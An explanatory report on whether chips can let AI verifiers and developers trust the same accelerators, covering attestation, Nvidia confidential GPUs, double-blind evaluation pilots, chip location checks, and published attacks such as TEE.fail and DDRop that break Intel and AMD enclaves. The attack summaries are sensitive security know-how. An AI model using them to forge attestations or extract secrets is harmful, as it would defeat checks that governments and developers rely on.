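# Chip security for AI verification: can a verifier and an AI developer both trust the same accelerators?

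## What each side needs from the chip

Chip security for AI verification is the study of whether hardware can be used to show that someone is following a rule about AI without exposing their secrets. A regulator or treaty might, for example, require every powerful model to pass certain tests before release, or ban training models above a certain size. Checking compliance means running or watching computations that their owner wants to keep private. The verifier, which may be a state, an institute or an auditor, does the checking. The developer, called the "prover" in much of the literature, is the party being checked. When the rule is between states, "developer" also covers the developer's government. The computations run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI data centres.

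Most of the difficulty appears when a verifier wants to test a developer's model with secret questions, say on whether it will help someone build a biological weapon. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies them has the model. The verifier keeps the questions secret because a developer that knew them could train the model to do well on exactly those. So both the weights and the questions go into one machine, which runs the model on the questions, grades the answers with a program that both sides have read, and releases only a verdict. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes this arrangement and says that the newest chips already allow some forms of it. It also warns that the confidentiality would probably not withstand every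 attack a state could mount.

### How each side could be cheated

The machine could print "pass" whatever the model did. The developer could load a different model with the dangerous knowledge trained out and keep selling the original. The questions could also leak, which would spoil this test and every later one that reused them.

The developer needs protection from false verdicts and, more importantly, from theft of its model weights. A false "fail" could block a product or give a rival state a pretext for an accusation. The verdict can also leak secrets, because it is egress, the security term for any information that leaves a chip, an enclosure or a building. A machine can leak a few bits each time by releasing its verdict slightly early or late, or by adding meaningless decimals to a score. Even a deliberate malfunction carries one bit per event, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview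 for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. This is too slow to steal a model of a trillion parameters, which at one byte each is eight trillion bits. But if a spy already has an encrypted copy of the weights, 256 leaked bits may be enough to give them the key.

Five requirements follow from these fears. Both sides need nearly all of them, though for different reasons.

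| Requirement | What the verifier fears without it | What the developer fears without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct execution of the agreed code | A fixed "pass" | A false "fail", or other code that copies the weights out |
| Secrecy from the operator and from the verifier | A developer that runs the machine reads the questions | The verifier, or whoever runs the machine for it, reads the weights |
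| Proof of the device's identity | A rigged machine poses as the agreed one | The weights go to a machine built to copy them |
| Resistance to tampering | The developer, as owner, opens the machine after the inspectors leave | Inspectors or site staff alter the machine |
| No hidden functions from the manufacturer | A chipmaker friendly to the developer built in a way to forge results | A chipmaker friendly to the verifier built in a way to leak data |

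### How a machine could give proof

Both sides first need the device to prove its identity, since their other needs depend on it. The device contains a secret key and a small amount of circuitry that guards it. Together these form the root of trust, on which all of the device's other security claims depend. When the device starts, it computes a hash of the code it loads, a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes. It then signs the hash with its key. This signed statement of what the device is and what code it is running is called an attestation. Each side compares the hash with that of the program it has read, checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and only then sends the key that unlocks its own encrypted input.

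The weights and the questions have to be unencrypted while the model runs, so they are kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor. The machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter the TEE, even with full control of the rest of the computer. Chipmakers sell the combination of isolation and attestation as confidential computing, and Nvidia offers it on its data-centre GPUs.

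All of this depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if a chip attests to its own location, anyone who extracts its private key can fake that location. In the shared test case, a developer with the key could do more damage by forging the attestation on an ordinary computer that displays the verifier's questions and prints "pass". The chip therefore needs protection against tampering, which comes in two levels. Tamper-evident hardware retains a trace of interference, and tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult.

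A machine that met all five requirements would still not catch a swapped model. To make a swap detectable, the developer has to commit cryptographically to the model. It publishes a hash of the weights when it puts the model into service, and the test machine hashes the weights it receives and compares the two. The hash does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot feasibly find other weights with the same hash. The verifier can commit to its questions in the same way, so that it cannot change them after seeing a result. Scher and Thiergart likewise want the code and weights under evaluation to match those in deployment or training. But a commitment only fixes which model the developer named. Confirming that customers are getting that model requires checking the machines that serve them.

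The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the parties depend on it, whether or not it deserves their confidence. In the test case, it includes the accelerator, the processor that controls it, the low-level software of both, the grading program, and the people and computers at the manufacturer that handle the keys. A flaw in any of these may be enough to invalidate the claim, so designers try to keep the base small. Even if every part works correctly, a bad test will still produce a worthless score, and Scher and Thiergart regard the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

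### Why one chip can satisfy one side and fail the other

If a firm in the developer's country made the chip and the developer keeps it in its own building, the developer has little reason to worry, because the weights never leave its premises. The verifier, however, has to rely on a sealed device controlled by the party it is checking. Stronger secrecy does not help the verifier, because a device that nobody can inspect can hide a rigged verdict as well as the weights. If the verifier supplies the device instead, the verifier has less reason to worry, but the developer has to trust a sealed device from the other side with its weights.

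*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. For chips, the problem is most acute when it comes to trusting the manufacturer. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. The fear is that someone will hide a malicious change, called a hardware trojan, in a chip during its design or manufacture. China might therefore reject an American accelerator that passed every test set by the US government, even if no one could identify a defect in it.

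### Production clusters and audit clusters

The requirements also differ between production clusters and audit clusters. A production cluster is the developer's own large set of accelerators for training or running its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), deals with the use of thousands of such chips over several months. An audit cluster, where the shared test case takes place, is a small set of accelerators used only to run checks on the developer's secret data.

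Baker and colleagues split verification into two jobs: confirming that a developer's declared uses comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An audit cluster can do much of the first by testing a declared model, or by re-running a sample of declared work to check whether the output matches. It cannot do the second alone, because a developer could submit flawless records for half of its chips and train a forbidden model on the other half. Some evidence therefore has to come from the production cluster and, for undeclared data centres, from outside it.

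A production chip has to do relatively little. It doesn't have to hide anything from its operator, because the verifier's secrets never enter it. The verifier needs a complete and accurate record of what ran, but if the record comes from somewhere else, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip. One candidate source is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a link so that someone can record or hash it. The developer needs assurance that only the agreed record gets out. The constraints are mostly practical. The chips are already installed, there are far too many to take apart, and their owner bought them for speed. Cankaya wants any addition to work with existing hardware, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

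All five requirements apply fully to the audit cluster, because it handles both sides' secrets unencrypted. They are easier to meet there, however, because the machines can be slow and the parties can buy them new, inspect samples destructively, guard the room together and scrap everything afterwards. If the verifier re-runs one workload in a thousand and each re-run takes as much compute as the original, a production cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs an audit cluster of about 100. Slower chips would raise that number, and Cankaya expects even sparse sampling to mean millions of workloads a day, so the audit cluster is small only relative to the production cluster.

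Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for the confidential computations. They think this is possible within a few years of serious effort. According to Baker and colleagues, small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built.

### From a regulator to a rival state

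How secure the hardware must be depends on who might attack it. The easier case is a company overseen by its own country's regulator. The company owns the machines, can open them, and employs capable engineers. But it does not run an intelligence service, and it is subject to laws that can compel documents, impose fines and protect whistleblowers. The company and the regulator may well both accept a chip from the same manufacturer.

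The hardest case involves state-level attackers, which have the money, staff, time and physical access of a leading intelligence service. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the developer is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and that the verifier is a similar alliance trying to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data. Harack and colleagues add that future treaties might have to cover AI that militaries and intelligence agencies use for secret work. They also point out that some agreements make each state both developer and verifier. Each state then has to accept in its own data centres any equipment it demands in the other's.

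Both ends of this range are relevant in late 2026. In September, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, a pledge that Apollo Research welcomes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The United States and China agreed that month on a "super intelligence" dialogue, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

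The companies have moved further than the governments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The arrangement covers six METR employees and excludes the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

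US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, not comprehensive AI governance. None of these arrangements, as the parties describe them, involves a machine like the one in the test case. At the companies, contracts and redactions serve that purpose for now.

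### The cheat who must stay hidden

Cankaya argues that defending against state-level attackers does not require perfect security everywhere. An attacker that doesn't care about exposure can keep trying until one method works, but a state inside an agreement normally wants to stay in it, or at least appear to comply, and a single failed attempt is enough to expose it. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. Cheating leaves such a state worse off on average when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the loss from exposure and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

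Random sampling can make *p* large even if the verifier checks only a small share of workloads. Suppose the verifier checks one workload in a thousand and always recognises a forbidden one when it checks it. A single forbidden workload then has a 0.1% chance of being caught. Across five thousand of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and a banned service with a substantial number of users would quickly pass five thousand. To hide that many workloads, a cheating developer would have to make the verifier's equipment keep producing plausible false records, since the verifier would notice if the equipment went silent.

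The argument has weak points, some of which Cankaya raises. An attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system and use only the methods that work reliably there, though each attempt would still have to beat every layer of defence at once. Attribution is a harder problem, because a hash that fails to match may mean cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. If cheaters can plausibly blame a malfunction, they lose little by being caught. But if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement collapses, and at a million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million still yields about one unexplained mismatch daily. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate beforehand and agreeing on steps of investigation that end in a finding of either fault or malice, but the draft doesn't specify those steps.

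Sampling works least well against theft. It catches violations that recur, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and discovering the theft does not recover them. Leaked questions are a smaller loss because the verifier can write new ones. A verifier can therefore often accept a good chance of detecting a false verdict, while a developer has reason to insist that the machine prevent the weights from leaking.

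## The case for relying on the chips already in use

The quickest way to meet these needs is to use machines that data centres already own. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and cloud companies rent out such machines. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outside evaluators used such a machine to test a proprietary Gemini model, in a setup that hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

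The case for starting now is that such a machine would be more secure than current practice, even if a determined attacker could break it. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface shows them to the developer and relies on a contract to keep them out of training. With the machine, the developer would have to break hardware to read them. Early use would also give both sides practice in agreeing on code and checking signatures, most of which would carry over to better chips. Harack and colleagues lend this view some support, finding that existing hardware is already enough to verify some international agreements.

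### Inside a confidential GPU

Nvidia publishes only overviews of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by reading patents, modifying the open parts of Nvidia's drivers and intercepting an H100's traffic.

The protection starts in the factory, which burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that GPU, nobody can change it, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key is genuine.

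When the GPU starts, it first runs a small program fixed in the silicon. Each stage of the start-up checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, a procedure called secure boot. The GPU also combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestations. A GPU running different firmware would have a different signing key.

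To do this, the GPU needs a CPU with its own TEE, from Intel or AMD. The CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also stops returning data for most requests from the rest of the computer. When Gu and colleagues scanned about four million register locations in confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked Nvidia what those were for.

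Software in the virtual machine then encrypts the model weights, copies them to a staging area in ordinary memory, and signals the GPU to fetch them. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, which a firewall blocks the host from accessing. Results return by the same route, and a counter attached to each message stops an attacker from replaying an old one.

A program inside the virtual machine checks whether the GPU is genuine. It collects a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, and uses an Nvidia online service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then requests the attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and compares these with correct values downloaded from another Nvidia service. A person outside the virtual machine receives this evidence along with the CPU's attestation of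 the software inside. Anyone can repeat the comparison, but Nvidia issues the GPU's identity, signs the firmware and publishes the correct values, so nobody has an independent list to compare with.

Gu and colleagues found that this design encrypts the important contents but leaves some of the labels readable. The operator can see when commands pass between CPU and GPU, and could reorder, repeat or drop them. The operator can also learn something about the size of large transfers from how long they take. In the test case, these leaks might hint at a model's structure without exposing its weights. The researchers could not inspect CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for running programs on the GPU, and the threat model excludes anyone who opens the chip's package to probe it.

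### From one chip to many

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. Developers split larger models across several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Hopper GPUs, including the H100, do not encrypt these connections. Their multi-GPU mode assigns the whole connected group to one user and treats the links as private, which protects a cloud customer from other customers but does not protect anyone from an operator who can tap the links.

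Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic and can divide a server's eight GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured 510 GB per second between two GPUs inside such a group, compared with about 11 GB per second between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. They also found that software outside the virtual machine controls the switches that join the GPUs, and that the user can't check that software or the routes it has set.

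The sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the memory packaged with the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, while Yin and Wang say the memory is behind a firewall but not encrypted. Yin and Wang rely partly on the work of Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100, so the question remains open. The answer matters to a developer whose rival might probe the chip.

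For an audit cluster, one Blackwell server may be enough. Its eight B200 GPUs together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, which can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and leave room for the computation. Larger jobs need more than one server, and confidential mode still blocks the fast path that lets a GPU exchange data directly with the network. A standard called TDISP would open a protected direct path, but according to Gu and colleagues, the first supporting code reached the Linux kernel only in February 2026. None of these studies measures confidential traffic between servers, and none covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

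Within one server, the slowdown from confidential computing depends far more on the software than on the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on eight B200s with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang did the same on the B300, a faster Blackwell chip.

| Workload in confidential mode | Slowdown | Measured by |
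|---|---|---|
| Pure arithmetic, one B300 | About 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight B200s, well configured | 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model on eight B200s, short answers | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running models on one B300, default settings | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a model on one B200, default settings | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
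| Training on eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s, 8-bit numbers | About 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at almost full speed, and the losses come from moving data. Every small transfer between CPU and GPU adds a fixed delay for encryption and staging. Ordinary serving software makes many such transfers and relies on overlapping them, which confidential mode prevents. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's B300 figures mostly come from single runs. Still, the teams agree on the mechanism, and the large slowdowns they report do not make the product look better.

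Even the worst of these figures is tolerable for an audit cluster, because losing 35–39% of the speed only makes a test take roughly 55–65% longer. Slowdowns matter more in production. A 10–13% loss in training is like losing that share of the cluster. That is already above the 10% ceiling Cankaya sets for the cost of verification equipment, and it excludes any slowdown from traffic between servers.

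### What other chipmakers offer

All these measurements come from Nvidia chips. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's trusted execution environment (TEE) as the only accelerator TEE entering large-scale use, and as available in production on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Gu and colleagues cite research on similar protection for other accelerators, including Graphcore's, but they cite no competing commercial product.

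Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, but it ran the Gemini test on an Nvidia H100 with an Intel CPU, rented through its own cloud. TPUs may still have the necessary features, but the best public demonstration provides no evidence either way. Anthropic distinguishes two designs for confidential work on an accelerator. In one, the accelerator has its own TEE. In the other, the system extends protection from the CPU's TEE to the accelerator. The second design might suit accelerators without a TEE, but it requires trusting whatever connects them to the CPU.

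Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the most important gap in the evidence for the hardest case, an agreement between the United States and China. Such an agreement would have to cover Chinese data centres that use these chips. The chips would need a root of trust that an American verifier could accept, and none of these studies tests one. The present evidence that the needed features "already ship" therefore covers only one American company's products.

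### The test case on a real machine

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, first tried the arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The institute and Anthropic each set up a server for its own assets and published a fake version of them, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. Both organisations then read and approved the code. Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation of a single H100 machine in Microsoft's cloud. The two servers sent their assets to this machine over encrypted channels. It ran the test, gave the result to the researcher and shut down.

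The pilot also used stand-ins for the real assets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and complete it. Because neither risked a real secret, it could not show that either would trust the machine with one, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. The researcher could also see the model's entire architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

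*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve of a safety benchmark and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. In AVERI's test, the full answers left the machine, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, whereas in the shared test case the machine grades the answers and releases only a verdict. The paper describes no step that compares the tested weights with those that serve Google's customers.

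Secret code was harder to handle than secret data. Google did not want to reveal all the software that runs Gemini, but hidden software might copy out the prompts. The plan was to let Google redact parts of its code while the machine checked that those parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Gemini depended on too much proprietary code for this to work within the project. Google told AVERI about this problem, and AVERI went ahead anyway.

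The table below marks everyone that the two sides would have to trust if they ran the shared test case on such a machine.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and the factory that makes its chips | The GPU's secret key, firmware, certificates and list of correct measurements | Make a rigged GPU pass as genuine |
| Intel or AMD | The CPU's equivalents | Open the virtual machine that holds both sides' secrets |
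| The host of the machine | The building and the power | Attack the hardware, or stop the test |
| The attestation service, if a party relies on one | The answer to whether the machine is genuine | Approve a false machine |
| The authors of the software inside | What happens to the weights, questions and results | Hide an exit for data, or fix the verdict |
| The operator of the NVLink switches, if there are several GPUs | The routes between GPUs | Change the routes without the user's knowledge |

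In the 2026 test, Google owned the model, supplied code that AVERI could not inspect, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also could not rebuild the protected operating system to confirm that it matched the published source, because the build uses Google's private signing keys.

Time and money could remove much of this dependence. A third party could host the machine, each side could check the attestation for itself, and Google could rewrite the hidden code. Trask and colleagues list several of these as future work. The US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations meant to protect both developers and the owners of test data.

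The system would still depend on the chipmakers. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with a hardware manufacturer to defeat it, so users can be confident in it if they think such collusion is unlikely. They add that the CPU maker's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot vary it to target a particular victim. Both arguments are reasonable for a company and its regulator, neither of which has much influence over Intel or Nvidia.

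These arguments are much weaker between rival states. If an American developer runs an American chip in an American cloud, one government has legal power over all three companies, and a Chinese verifier has no reason to think that they would act independently. Uniform firmware doesn't help much either, because a flaw in every chip would also be in the verifier's. Even without collusion, the approach depends on TEEs, which researchers have repeatedly broken. Anthropic calls confidential inference only "one component" of its effort to protect its model weights.

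### Commitments from production chips

An audit machine shows what one model does. Harack and colleagues propose connecting that result to the rest of a data centre by having production chips commit to their data, which a neutral site checks later.

In one possible version of such a scheme, the production system hashes the code, weights, inputs and outputs while a job runs, and signs the hash. The verifier receives the hash, and the developer keeps the data. Some weeks later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data, encrypted, to a small data centre that both sides have inspected. The data centre checks that the data produce the same hashes, re-runs the jobs or applies an agreed test, and reports only whether the jobs complied.

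This approach is attractive because rival states would mostly have to secure one neutral site rather than every data centre, although whether they could trust that site is a separate problem. The developer also has to finalise its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose.

The scheme is weakest when the record of a job is signed. A developer that controls the signing key could sign the hash of a permitted job while the chip runs a forbidden one, and re-running the permitted job later at the neutral site would reveal nothing wrong. To prevent this, either the chip must resist tampering by its owner or the verifier needs separate evidence of how busy each chip was. Nvidia's attestation does not supply that evidence, because the GPU's report describes firmware and settings rather than a history of jobs. The software that records the jobs would have to run inside the CPU's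 TEE, so the production cluster would have to run in confidential mode, which would slow it down.

Harack and colleagues judge that a rule about data-centre computations would be unverifiable if states adopted it now, and their scheme needs purpose-built verification hardware as well as the neutral site. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss, so the commitments would have to come from small sites as well as large ones. Their findings support starting now as a way to learn, but not the claim that existing chips are enough.

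### Location checks and who benefits

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the largest verification programme now running on AI chips, has the narrower task of identifying a customer's GPUs and checking their location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The US Commerce Department will use the results in audits, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

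Before Nvidia released its location feature, TRT World reported that the company planned to offer it as optional software. The feature combines the GPU's confidential-computing functions with the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a signed reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check therefore works as long as the signing key stays in the chip.

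This is useful for export control because it shows the US government that a GPU sold to, for example, a Malaysian cloud company has not moved to China. Its use on more than 100,000 GPUs shows that it works outside a laboratory. However, it cannot find chips whose owners never install the software, and the only sign that a GPU has been smuggled is that it has stopped reporting. It also does not show what the chips compute.

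This approach also gives confidence to only one side. An American company holds the keys, writes the software, runs the servers that measure the delay, and supports audits by an American department. The country hosting the chips gets no matching assurance about data centres in the United States. A foreign program inspects its machines and reports to an outside server, and the country has only the manufacturer's word that the program sends nothing else. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could act as backdoors, which the company denies.

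Having Chinese chipmakers track their exports for Beijing would not fix this. Each government would then know more about the chips its own companies had sold abroad, but a treaty between the two would depend mainly on the chips each country keeps at home. The only company able to vouch for the identity of one of those chips may answer to the government under inspection.

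## Whether current chips resist an owner with physical access

The Gemini test and Nvidia's location check both depend on secret keys staying inside the hardware. Chipmakers designed the protection for those keys with cloud computing in mind, where the customer chooses who looks after the machine. A bank that rents a confidential GPU from Microsoft wants protection from a dishonest administrator and from other customers. It trusts Microsoft to keep intruders out of the building, and Microsoft would lose business if anyone caught it opening servers to read customers' data.

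Verification reverses this arrangement, because the developer owns the machine and the chip has to resist the party that controls the building. The developer can open a server at night, spend a month on it, and practise beforehand on identical servers that no inspector will ever see. According to Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the usual adversary in the cloud is an operator who wants to cut corners, while the adversary under a treaty is a state that wants to train models in secret and may have leverage over the chipmakers.

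Some blockchain networks have already relied on chips to resist their owners, letting anyone join with their own server if it presents a valid attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that chipmakers expect a server's operator to protect it physically, whereas these networks use the chips to avoid trusting the operator. The researchers broke the protection of several such systems. On BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars in value each month for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could have read secrets and traded ahead of users without detection. A developer that hosts its own audit machine has the same physical access as that operator and more to gain from cheating.

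### What the manufacturers promise

Nvidia has never claimed that its chips would be secure in this situation. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists software attacks and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the H100 should withstand, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Basic physical attacks include the use of interposers, small devices that sit on a connection inside the server and read or alter the data passing through it. Nvidia's stated goal is that an attacker should learn nothing from an interposer on the link between CPU and GPU, or on the server's main memory.

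Later generations have not removed the exclusion. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats both lists unchanged for Blackwell, even though Blackwell encrypts its NVLink connections. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack at nearly full speed. This is an improvement in scale, but it is little evidence of protection against an owner with tools.

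Nvidia's promise about main memory also depends on Intel and AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of data in the host's memory to these CPU makers, and both exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigation. In the shared test case, the model weights and the secret questions both pass through the CPU's virtual machine on their way to the GPU, so a weakness in the CPU's memory protection exposes them even if the GPU is secure.

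The manufacturers openly say that these chips cannot resist an owner with physical access, so a verifier that relies on them to do so is using them beyond their stated limits. Intel published the limits of its chips in 2021, years before the attacks.

### Attacks on the server's memory

The CPU encrypts everything it writes to the memory modules. Intel's older design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel gave up that variation. On both Intel's and AMD's server chips, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. The CPU also cannot detect when the data it reads back is an old copy.

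Researchers have exploited these weaknesses in Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on either TDX or SEV-SNP.

Two teams published attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM in 2025, both against older servers with DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the devices used in these attacks cost $50 to $1,000. In TEE.fail, the WireTap researchers and others then extended the work to current servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the server's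 operating system. Many intruders would lack that control, but an owner already has it.

The most recent device is cheaper and harder to notice than earlier ones. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that drops some writes to memory, so the CPU keeps using old data. Earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which a careful verifier might have noticed. DDRop runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that it costs under $200 and that the researchers have released the design and code.

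| Attack | Products | Access and cost | What the attacker gained | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 servers | Device on the memory connection; $50–$1,000 | Protected data, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 servers | As for WireTap | Power to read and change protected data, including attestation keys | Out of scope; an integrity setting on newer CPUs can help |
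| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | Device plus control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel: the attestation key. AMD: signing keys inside a protected virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | Brief access plus control of the server's software; under $200 | Intel TDX: full control of a protected virtual machine and forged attestations. AMD: more limited interference | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

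None of these attacks extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's memory is inside the chip's package, where a device in a memory slot cannot reach it. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 does not encrypt that memory, but an attacker would have to get inside the package to read it. That is presumably the kind of sophisticated attack Nvidia excludes.

This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can pass the GPU's attestation check without attacking the GPU. Using a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They could then run software with no protection and still pass both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. The Gemini test also paired an Intel CPU with an Nvidia GPU, and Google, the developer, ran the cloud. Nobody has suggested that Google tampered with the machine, but AVERI, the evaluator, could not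 have ruled out tampering from the attestation alone.

### Attacks through software alone

An owner also controls the software outside the protected virtual machine, and several recent attacks require only that control. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (January 2026) reported a flaw that lets the host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had already released updates for most of the affected server chips.

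In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that interferes with how AMD's server chips route data to memory during startup. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it succeeded every time, gave the host full access to protected memory and could forge attestations. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) disclosed another attack on the same routing system that also forged attestations. Neither attack required touching the hardware.

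Intel's TDX has had similar problems. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host's software take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel sent customers the fixes between September and December 2025, before the findings became public in February 2026.

The manufacturers could repair each of these flaws after someone reported it. But AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public did. An intelligence service that had found the flaw first would have had no reason to tell AMD, and could have used it throughout those eight months.

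### Why a stolen key is worse than stolen data

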